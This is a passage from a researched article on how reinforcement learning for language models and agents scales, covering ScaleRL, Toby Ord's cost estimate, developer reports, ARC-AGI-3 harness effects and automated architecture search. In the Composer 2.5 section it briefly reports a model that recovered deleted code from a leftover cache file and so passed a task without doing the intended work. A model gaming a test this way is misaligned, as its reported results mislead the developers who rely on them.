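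The highest ratio in these disclosures rose from under 4% to over 100% in about a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cursor's is the company's own claim and covers all post-training.

RL experiments have grown too. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one test of a design choice can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the upper figure equals R1-Zero's whole RL run. The RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from November 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours.

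### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues tested whether a short RL run can predict the result of a long one. Their study, done mostly at Meta and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most runs, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. They held back another 1,000 problems and, after every 100 updates, measured the model's pass rate on them, which is the share of its attempts that were correct.

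They found that the pass rate roughly follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, so it can gain at most 40 points. If C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the model gains half of that after 2,000 GPU-hours, reaching 40%. After 8,000 GPU-hours it has made 1/(1 + 2,000/8,000), or 80%, of the gain and reaches 52%. If B were 2, it would be at about 58% at the same point.

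Now suppose that a second method has a higher ceiling of 70% but a C_mid of 6,000 hours, with B again equal to 1:

| GPU-hours | First method (ceiling 60%) | Second method (ceiling 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| 8,000 | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| 14,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 32,000 | 57.6% | 62.1% |
| 64,000 | 58.8% | 65.7% |

A company that stopped both tests at 8,000 hours and kept the leader would choose the wrong method for a long run. It could avoid this mistake by fitting a curve to each test, which would show the first method flattening out and the second still climbing.

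Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual pass rate stayed close to the prediction and approached the predicted ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of formula researchers normally use for pretraining, did much worse and gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data.

The prediction was easier than it sounds, though. According to the fitted values, the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach about 98% by 100,000, so any forecast of a small improvement would have been nearly right. The DeepMind game study was a harder test, because it predicted runs with a hundred times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

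### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a standard RL method and changed one thing at a time. Some changes raised the performance at which training levels off as compute increases, and one of the largest gains came from reducing rounding errors.

Their runs used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to train the model. The model may have changed slightly by the time an answer reaches the training GPUs, so the training program divides the new version's probability for each word by the old version's and uses this ratio to adjust the update. But the two groups of GPUs run different software, so rounding can shift the ratio even when the model is the same. When the researchers switched to more precise 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

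If the fit is right, no amount of extra training could have made up for those rounding errors. However, the lower ceiling was estimated from a short run. The baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so nobody could check what performance it would have reached.

The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by returning one choice at a time to its original setting and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions now had nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin of error, and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even removing the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped a larger model called Scout.

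Most choices therefore affected only efficiency once the rest of the recipe was good, but some of the same choices had raised the ceiling of a weaker recipe. Khatri and colleagues suggest that several parts of ScaleRL protect against instability, so the others can compensate when one is missing. Clune similarly argued that the value of a building block of intelligence depends on what it is combined with. The ScaleRL paper's abstract lists the way of coordinating the two groups of GPUs among the choices that affect only efficiency, but according to an appendix it also changes the ceiling.

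Other ways to raise the ceiling slowed learning at first. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but it also raised C_mid from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours. Allowing the model to write longer answers had almost the same effect. In both cases, the setting that was ahead in a short test ended up behind. Model size mattered more. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

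Like the reversal in Craftax, these are a problem for a search that drops weak candidates early. Fitting a curve to each candidate helps, but each candidate then has to train long enough for the curve's shape to show. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours takes about eight days on 80 GPUs, so testing a thousand recipes this way would take 80,000 GPUs about eight days. The largest AI companies could afford that for a model this small, but a university could hardly afford one of the tests.

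ScaleRL also measures a narrow kind of progress, because the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate maths competition rose too, and in a run that mixed maths with programming, performance on each followed a predictable curve. These results don't show whether such gains carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

### Ord's estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL on language models scales so poorly that it would soon become too expensive to take much further. His evidence was two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students. One chart shows accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer a question. A reasoning model uses more inference compute when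 it writes a longer chain of thought, the working before its answer.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. Because the RL line was about half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute rather than two, or 10,000 times as much.

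His own readings give a figure nearer 4,000, which shows how rough the method is. A later OpenAI chart supports the larger figure, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. He assumed that the same improvement would need about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore about a million times the RL compute. The figure of 1,000 is the weakest part of this estimate. He cites Jones's board-game experiments for it, but Jones found that ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the compute for looking ahead. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the compute for looking ahead, and the estimated increase in RL compute would fall from a million times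 to about 50,000 times.

Even so, RL was a bargain while it was a small part of the total. Suppose that a company keeps its pretraining compute at 1 unit and increases RL tenfold at each step:

| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increases in RL compute add little to total training compute, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged from a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch that xAI had already reached this point. He estimated that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. For another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres, each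 the size of the whole current site.

He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. After that, companies would have to rely mainly on inference compute, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says Ord's data is thin because he estimated slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. It also argues that better methods can make the slope steeper. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's methods had improved that much since o3, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost.

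*DeepSearch* (2025) gives another example of a better method. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer in the usual way brought diminishing gains, while an agent that explored a tree of possible solution steps learned more from its compute.

But ScaleRL's steep rise is short. According to its fitted curve, a model needs only about four times the compute to go from a fifth of its total gain to four fifths, and soon afterwards it stops improving. To improve it further, developers need a larger model, longer answers or new problems, all of which require more resources.

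Some commenters on Ord's essay questioned his explanation of the shallow slope, which he had linked to how little information each reward carries. One commenter pointed out that if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its line would start further to the right but be just as steep. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Longer answers could have that effect. DeepSeek R1's answers grew fairly steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. The same commenter guessed that RL would need between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much compute to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, rather than a million times. He also expected RL to improve as companies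 spent more on new problems, since early runs had often reused a small set.

Another commenter noted that some skills are hard to learn from text. A company might therefore put most of its compute into RL even if pretraining improved ordinary test scores with less compute.

### Does RL raise the limit on longer thinking?

More inference compute improves a model's performance only up to a limit, and one commenter argued that RL is valuable because it raises that limit. GPT-5 with a huge amount of inference compute is much better than GPT-4 with a huge amount, so its limit is higher. He asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model by thinking for 100 times as long, as Ord's rule of thumb seems to imply.

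Ord replied that RL does let models make good use of longer chains of thought, and that most of its benefit comes from this. He was arguing that the developer pays for RL during training and then also pays for the longer answers. Epoch AI largely agrees. It says RL has made tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, and that these tasks often need long answers.

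Ord and the commenter still disagreed about whether people would pay. Ord noted that many users spend about a dollar a day on AI and doubted that most would pay more than ten. The commenter thought they would, because agents that could complete longer tasks would be worth more. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much.

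*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence about how much extra inference compute helps. It tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, and compared them with the simple strategy of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. If one player makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, the first player will have the best of the eleven results 10 times out of 11, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. This strategy therefore gains 400 points from every tenfold increase in compute.

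Several agents gained more than this at first, because they could build on their earlier work. But at the largest budgets, with results combined across all the problems, all four were gaining less, so a fresh start was worth more than continuing. On one problem, dividing the tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 Elo points better than using them all in one long session. So if companies come to rely on inference compute, letting one agent think for longer will eventually stop being a good way to use it. The best human contestants in one programming competition, by contrast, kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

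These experiments used finished models, so they don't show how much RL had raised each agent's limit. The fairest test would be to take copies of one model from several stages of its RL training and give each copy more and more inference compute.

### What developers reported in 2026

Several companies have published RL curves for their own models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported log-linear growth in two scores on the training problems, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. One score was the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the other was the chance that at least one of 16 does. Since the second score rose too, RL wasn't just making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve within 16 tries. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that Meta had kept out of training.

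This offers some support for the idea that RL raises the limit on extra inference, though 16 attempts is far too few to find that limit. It doesn't contradict Ord, whose own estimate assumes a log-linear curve. He and Meta could disagree only about how steep the curve is and how much compute it takes. Meta measured RL compute in training steps, and each step takes more compute when answers get longer, so a line that looks straight and steep when plotted against steps can be much shallower when plotted against FLOP.

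Microsoft AI also reported log-linear improvement over thousands of steps, for a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning before RL. Its published curve joins several runs. Some collapsed, often because of the same kind of small numerical mismatch that Khatri and colleagues had found. When a run collapsed, the team trained a fresh copy of the model on about a million of the run's successful answers and continued from there. The team also switched to newer base models and raised the limit on answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The curve shows that a team can keep improving a model for a long time, but not how much of the improvement came from RL compute alone.

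The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, according to Microsoft AI, so this kind of test can hardly measure further progress.

Microsoft AI trained three specialists with RL, one for science and maths, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by training a single model on their answers. DeepSeek uses a similar approach for its V4 models. Both approaches are more complicated than the simplest way to scale up one method, which would be to teach a single model everything in one long RL run.

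SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* makes a stronger claim for RL. It says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that RL and other post-training produced all the gains over that 18-month period. If that is right, RL improved OpenAI's models a great deal while it took little compute, as Ord says, but the claim doesn't show what the next hundredfold increase in RL compute would bring.

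Cursor's Composer 1.5 is a more direct test, because its post-training had already passed the point where Ord expected RL to become expensive. Cursor says the model kept improving on the company's internal coding benchmark as RL increased, but outsiders can't check that curve. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later model, Composer 2.5, third on its index of coding agents. The ranking shows that the later model is good, but it doesn't measure how the model's ability grew with compute.

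Cursor and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, so Cursor doesn't plan to rely on more RL alone. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a model that predicts text better before RL also performs better after it, which is one reason to train a larger model. This is consistent with Scout's higher ceiling. Pretraining and RL seem to add to each other, so a company that expanded only one would probably waste compute.

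Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two other limits that more chips wouldn't remove. One is the problem Karpathy complained about, which has grown worse because an attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Cursor adds a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

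The other is a shortage of suitable tasks. During training, Composer learned to solve most of its problems, and a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. Cursor therefore used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code, so it passed the test without doing the work the task was meant to teach.

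## Do agents trained at scale cope with unfamiliar tasks?

The training curves for games and language models mostly come from tests that closely resemble the training. DeepMind's Craftax agents were tested on new levels of a game they had already practised, and the ScaleRL models on new maths problems from a collection they had trained on. The LessWrong proposal for a large search would give most of its points to an agent that played a new game well on its first try after practising a hundred others.

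### Training on generated games

Clune's outer loop is meant to produce agents that learn new tasks quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a network that practises telling many pairs of animals apart, with just a few pictures of each. Testers then measure how quickly it learns a new pair, such as cats and horses. The new pair belongs to the same family of tasks, so an agent can do well on this kind of test and still fail at tasks outside it.

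In 2021, DeepMind applied the idea to games with XLand, a simulated 3D playground. A program varied the landscape, the objects and the players' goals, and the agents practised on hundreds of thousands of these games. The training system kept choosing games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, much as POET did with its obstacle courses.

DeepMind then tested the agents on games it had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in nearly all of these games. An agent without a ready solution would often move objects around until an arrangement earned reward, then leave them there. But earning some reward is a weak test, and all the games were built from the same few elements, such as holding an object, standing near it or seeing another player.

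DeepMind's Adaptive Agent followed in 2023. Its version of XLand had hidden rules that the agent had to discover by experimenting. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched. The agent got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Its parameters stayed fixed during these tries, so anything it learned about the task had to be in its memory, a transformer. On many tasks it improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did.

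The team also varied the factors separately. Agents adapted better when they had larger networks, longer memories or a larger pool of training tasks. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability made training much more efficient than picking them at random. Hoppmann and Scholz also discuss the role of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

These results support the scaling view, since one general design kept improving as DeepMind made it larger. They also support Clune's emphasis on environments, because the larger networks needed a program that could supply enough varied tasks. But DeepMind trained and tested the Adaptive Agent only in XLand, so the results don't show whether it could learn a game made by someone else.

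### Games made for people

SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, plays commercial video games and follows instructions such as "build a shelter". It is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and plays by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it partly on recordings of people playing, then had it practise by itself on tasks that Gemini proposed and scored.

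DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games kept out of its main training: ASKA, a survival game about Vikings, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 did much better in them than the first SIMA had, though still worse than people. It also had trouble with long tasks and could remember only a short stretch of play.

It is hard to say how unfamiliar Minecraft was to SIMA 2, because the internet has many guides to the game and Gemini, the model SIMA 2 is built on, was trained on internet text. That training helps the agent play but makes Minecraft a less informative test of how it copes with unfamiliar tasks. Any agent built on a language model may similarly have been trained on descriptions of the test game. XLand agents did not have this advantage, since they learned only from practice.

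Testing a model on a game released after its training data ends avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, the game is a sequel and has a lot in common with the first one. This was also a single win, and nobody reported how many attempts the model would have needed on average.

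### How maths practice changed other skills

Developers of language models hope that training them on subjects where answers can be checked automatically, such as maths, will also improve them in other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They trained both with RL on the same 48,000 maths problems for 200 updates. Each update used 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million answers per model in total.

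Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

The Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions. That difference, rather than the two designs, could explain some of the divergence. Either way, a developer couldn't have predicted the effect on other tasks from the improvement in maths.

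Cheng and colleagues also trained copies of both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. This generally harmed other skills more than RL did, and Gemma got worse at everything outside maths. Qwen declined less, perhaps because the solutions came from a similar model, and its copy trained by imitation beat the versions trained with RL on a set of graduate-level science questions.

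The team then tested whether they could predict the effects of more RL. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates and continued Qwen's training to 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The predictions were good for maths but less reliable for programming and planning. A model's performance on the subject it is trained on is apparently easier to predict than its performance on other subjects.

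### One try or a thousand

Like Meta with Muse Spark, Cheng and colleagues checked whether RL had only made their models more consistent, but they allowed far more than 16 tries. Success on one try is called Pass@1. Pass@1024 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If its chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p, then:

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

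Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions when averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. Its Pass@1 is about 15%, but its Pass@1024 is nearly 100%, because it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If, after training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, its Pass@1 rises to 45% while its Pass@1024 falls to 50%.

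Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, maths training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, although its Pass@1 fell. Large gains in Pass@1024 generally came on tasks where the original model had rarely succeeded.

The choice of training problems also mattered. One Qwen model was trained only on maths, and another on both maths and programming. On a set of programming-contest problems, this measure rose for one model and fell for the other.

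### Fewer strategies, but some new ones

To find out what had changed, the team compared 16 answers Qwen gave before training with 16 it gave afterward on each of 240 questions. A language model summarized each answer's strategy and grouped similar strategies. Exhaustive search and algebra would count as different strategies, for instance, but two ways of writing the same algebra would not.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that were at least a certain distance apart in a list. The original model used three strategies. After training, all 16 answers used the same one, a binary search for the nearest values, which is a fast method that repeatedly halves a sorted list.

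But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

This doesn't prove that RL invented those strategies. If the original model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, there is a 72% chance that a sample of 16 answers will miss it. A second sample from the original model would probably also include a few strategies missing from the first. A much better test would be to look for the supposedly new strategies in a thousand of the original model's answers.

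Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which RL creates no new strategies at all. It treats an answer as two steps, choosing a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. If RL continues for long enough and the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, then on a new problem:

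success after RL = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured)

P is the original model's probability of choosing such a strategy, and a valid strategy is one that works on the new problem. Suppose the original model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, and maths training favours A and D. The trained model then chooses only between those two, in the original ratio of 50 to 5:

| The only strategy that works | Success before RL | Success after RL |
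|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 91% |
| B | 30% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 9% |

The same training can therefore greatly improve a model on one unfamiliar task and ruin it on another. It can also affect two models differently if they started with different preferences. The theoretical model behind these predictions is a big simplification, because it assumes that RL doesn't change how the network represents a problem, and the team's results match it only broadly. If it is roughly right, though, extra RL on a narrow set of tasks won't reliably produce a general agent. Developers would need training tasks varied enough to reward nearly all useful strategies.

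### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent test of unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, the third set of puzzles from the foundation Chollet helped start. The first two sets used still grids, but this one uses small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each of the 135 games was solved by at least one person who had no instructions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

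The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on whether it finishes. For each completed level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't count as an action. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only about 48% on the public games.

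The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 was 0.37%, which became 0.50% after a revision in April. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July, when the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the same kind of simple interface, and 99.9% with a more elaborate one.

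| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Semi-private | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games but has to send them to AI companies' servers during testing. OpenAI itself ran the tests of Sol on the public games.

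Astra also needed little experience of each game. With OpenAI's memory features and the most reasoning, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements.

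### What the harness changed

Astra's two scores came from the same model. The difference was in how much the harness let it remember.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the private reasoning Sol uses to work out its next move after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

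ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model decide what to put in its notes, a task ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to manage. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each developer designed for its own model. OpenAI's models are trained to rely on retained reasoning, so the standard harness is itself unfamiliar to them.

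With the adapter, less reasoning hardly mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, and the adapter run cost less. If the model produced no private reasoning at the lowest setting, keeping its reasoning can't explain the gain there, and the more likely cause would be how the adapter handles a long history. ARC Prize reports one run per setting, so small differences, such as 98.6% against 99.9%, mean little.

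Here, better design achieved what more compute did not. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem without retraining anything, and they found it by reading what the agent had done, as Byrnes would expect, rather than by testing thousands of scaffolds. The model still matters a great deal. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory features, although that was on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder. With the standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

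According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

People can also build scaffolds around particular games. The Decoder reported that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on the public games. Tycho has the model build a working simulation of each game and test it against what happens in the game. Since anyone can study the public games, that score is weaker evidence of how well it would do on new ones. OpenAI's memory features are general-purpose, and the company also uses them in its ordinary products, so Astra's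 score is harder to dismiss.

### What Astra may have practised

A high score on unseen games is much stronger evidence of generality if the model has never practised similar ones. The 25 public games show what kind of puzzle to expect, so a company could generate thousands more with a program and train a model on them with RL. If Astra was trained this way, it resembles the XLand agents, which coped well with new games from a familiar family. ARC Prize's scores don't show whether it was, because they count the actions a model takes during the test and not its earlier practice. Sutskever's suspicion that companies choose RL environments resembling public tests applies here too.

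Leaks are another possibility. AI companies have to agree not to keep data from the semi-private games, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some information may leak over time. It watches for this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. The public games are supposed to be harder, yet Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). Sol may have had some familiarity with the public games, or the gap may just be variation between runs.

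ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events, unlike work in an office or a hospital. Astra passes the LessWrong proposal's test for the next game, at least if the hundred games before it included small puzzles of this kind. The proposal also gave extra points for combining skills from very different fields, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

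## Has automated search found better agent designs?

OpenAI's researchers improved GPT-5.6 Sol's memory settings by hand, but a program could also try many such changes and keep the best. Large searches of this kind began around 2016 and have since covered every level of an agent's architecture, as well as the rules agents learn by. In each search, people fixed most of the system and let a program vary the rest, and none was meant to find a general agent.

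### Choosing from a menu of parts

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "controller" network to design image classifiers. The controller described each classifier layer by layer, choosing details such as filter size. The program then trained that classifier and used its accuracy as the reward for training the controller with reinforcement learning. People supplied the options the controller could choose from, the training method and the test, which used a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10.

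The search trained 12,800 classifiers on about 800 GPUs over four weeks, or roughly 540,000 GPU-hours. The best one mislabelled 3.65% of the test photographs, only 0.09 percentage points less than the best hand-designed network of a similar type. A second search, for a component of a language model, gained more, lowering the record perplexity on a standard collection of text by 3.6, to 62.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one.

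*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real et al., 2018) used evolution instead of a controller. The program kept 100 networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, made one random change to the copy, trained it and deleted the oldest network. Because even the best network was eventually deleted, a design lasted only if its descendants also scored well, which removed designs that had scored well once by luck.

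This search trained about 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in a week, or about 76,000 GPU-hours. It designed a small block on CIFAR-10, and the researchers then stacked many copies of it into a much larger network. That network set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand classes. So a design found in small trials also worked at a larger size and on another test. The lower-compute version of the million-candidate search depends on designs carrying over in this way.

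More searching wouldn't have helped much, though. When Real and colleagues ran evolution and RL on the same set of possible designs and the same hardware, evolution improved faster at first, but both were approaching the same accuracy. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) then showed that picking designs at random and stopping the weak ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. A second version, in which the random candidates shared parameters, set a record for automated search on the same text collection. If random choices work that well, nearly all the possible designs must have been good, and the people who chose that set had already done most of the design work.

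### Why transformers prevailed all the same

People designed the transformer, which appeared in 2017, when these searches were attracting a lot of attention. A search among convolutional layers could not have found it, because the search space did not include the transformer's arrangement of attention blocks. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) points out that conventional architecture search optimizes within a space that somebody has specified. The paper's method uses a language model to write complete networks, without a seed design or a hand-written list of options.

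Researchers soon applied automated search to the transformer. In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) started evolution from the human design and found a variant that translated as well as the large original with 37.6% fewer parameters. But in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested dozens of published changes, including the Evolved Transformer, in a single codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. A change that helps with one team's code and settings often does little with another's.

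An automated search would have to find a much better design to make switching from transformers worthwhile. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a design that needs 10% less compute gains a company only as much as three or four weeks of that growth. A new design would also have to run quickly on chips and software that engineers have spent years tuning for transformers.

### Starting from basic operations

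In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to search without a menu of ready-made components. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction and one that learned from the correct answer. The programs started empty, and evolution could add or change instructions such as "multiply these two matrices". None of the instructions were specific to neural networks or how to train them.

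On simple tasks, evolutionary search rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent. It later added techniques that people also use, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the parameters over time. The best program scored 84.1% at telling apart two classes of small images, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It also outscored the hand-designed network on images from other datasets.

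The search method mattered more in AutoML-Zero than it had with a menu, and evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks got harder. There were also far more possible programs to search, and even for simple tasks, good ones could be as rare as one in 10¹². The search was feasible because the tasks were tiny, so each processor core could test thousands of programs a second. A search that had to train a large network for every test would be far slower. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a search can rediscover human ideas with little help, but some of those ideas were several decades old.

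### A learning rule discovered by many agents

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to the search described in the LessWrong proposal, because it uses many agents in many environments to produce a better way of making agents. It searches for a learning rule, the part of an RL system that turns experience into parameter changes. In A2C, for example, people wrote this rule.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how they replaced such a rule with a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It reads an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has defined, and the meta-network can give them one. Discovery then works as follows:

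1. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the agents learn nothing useful from it.
2. A large population of agents trains with this shared rule, each in its own environment.
3. The program measures how well the agents perform and calculates how each parameter of the meta-network should change to make them learn better. This calculation is called a meta-gradient.
4. The program makes those changes and repeats the process. At the end, it freezes the rule, and new agents use it to learn from scratch.

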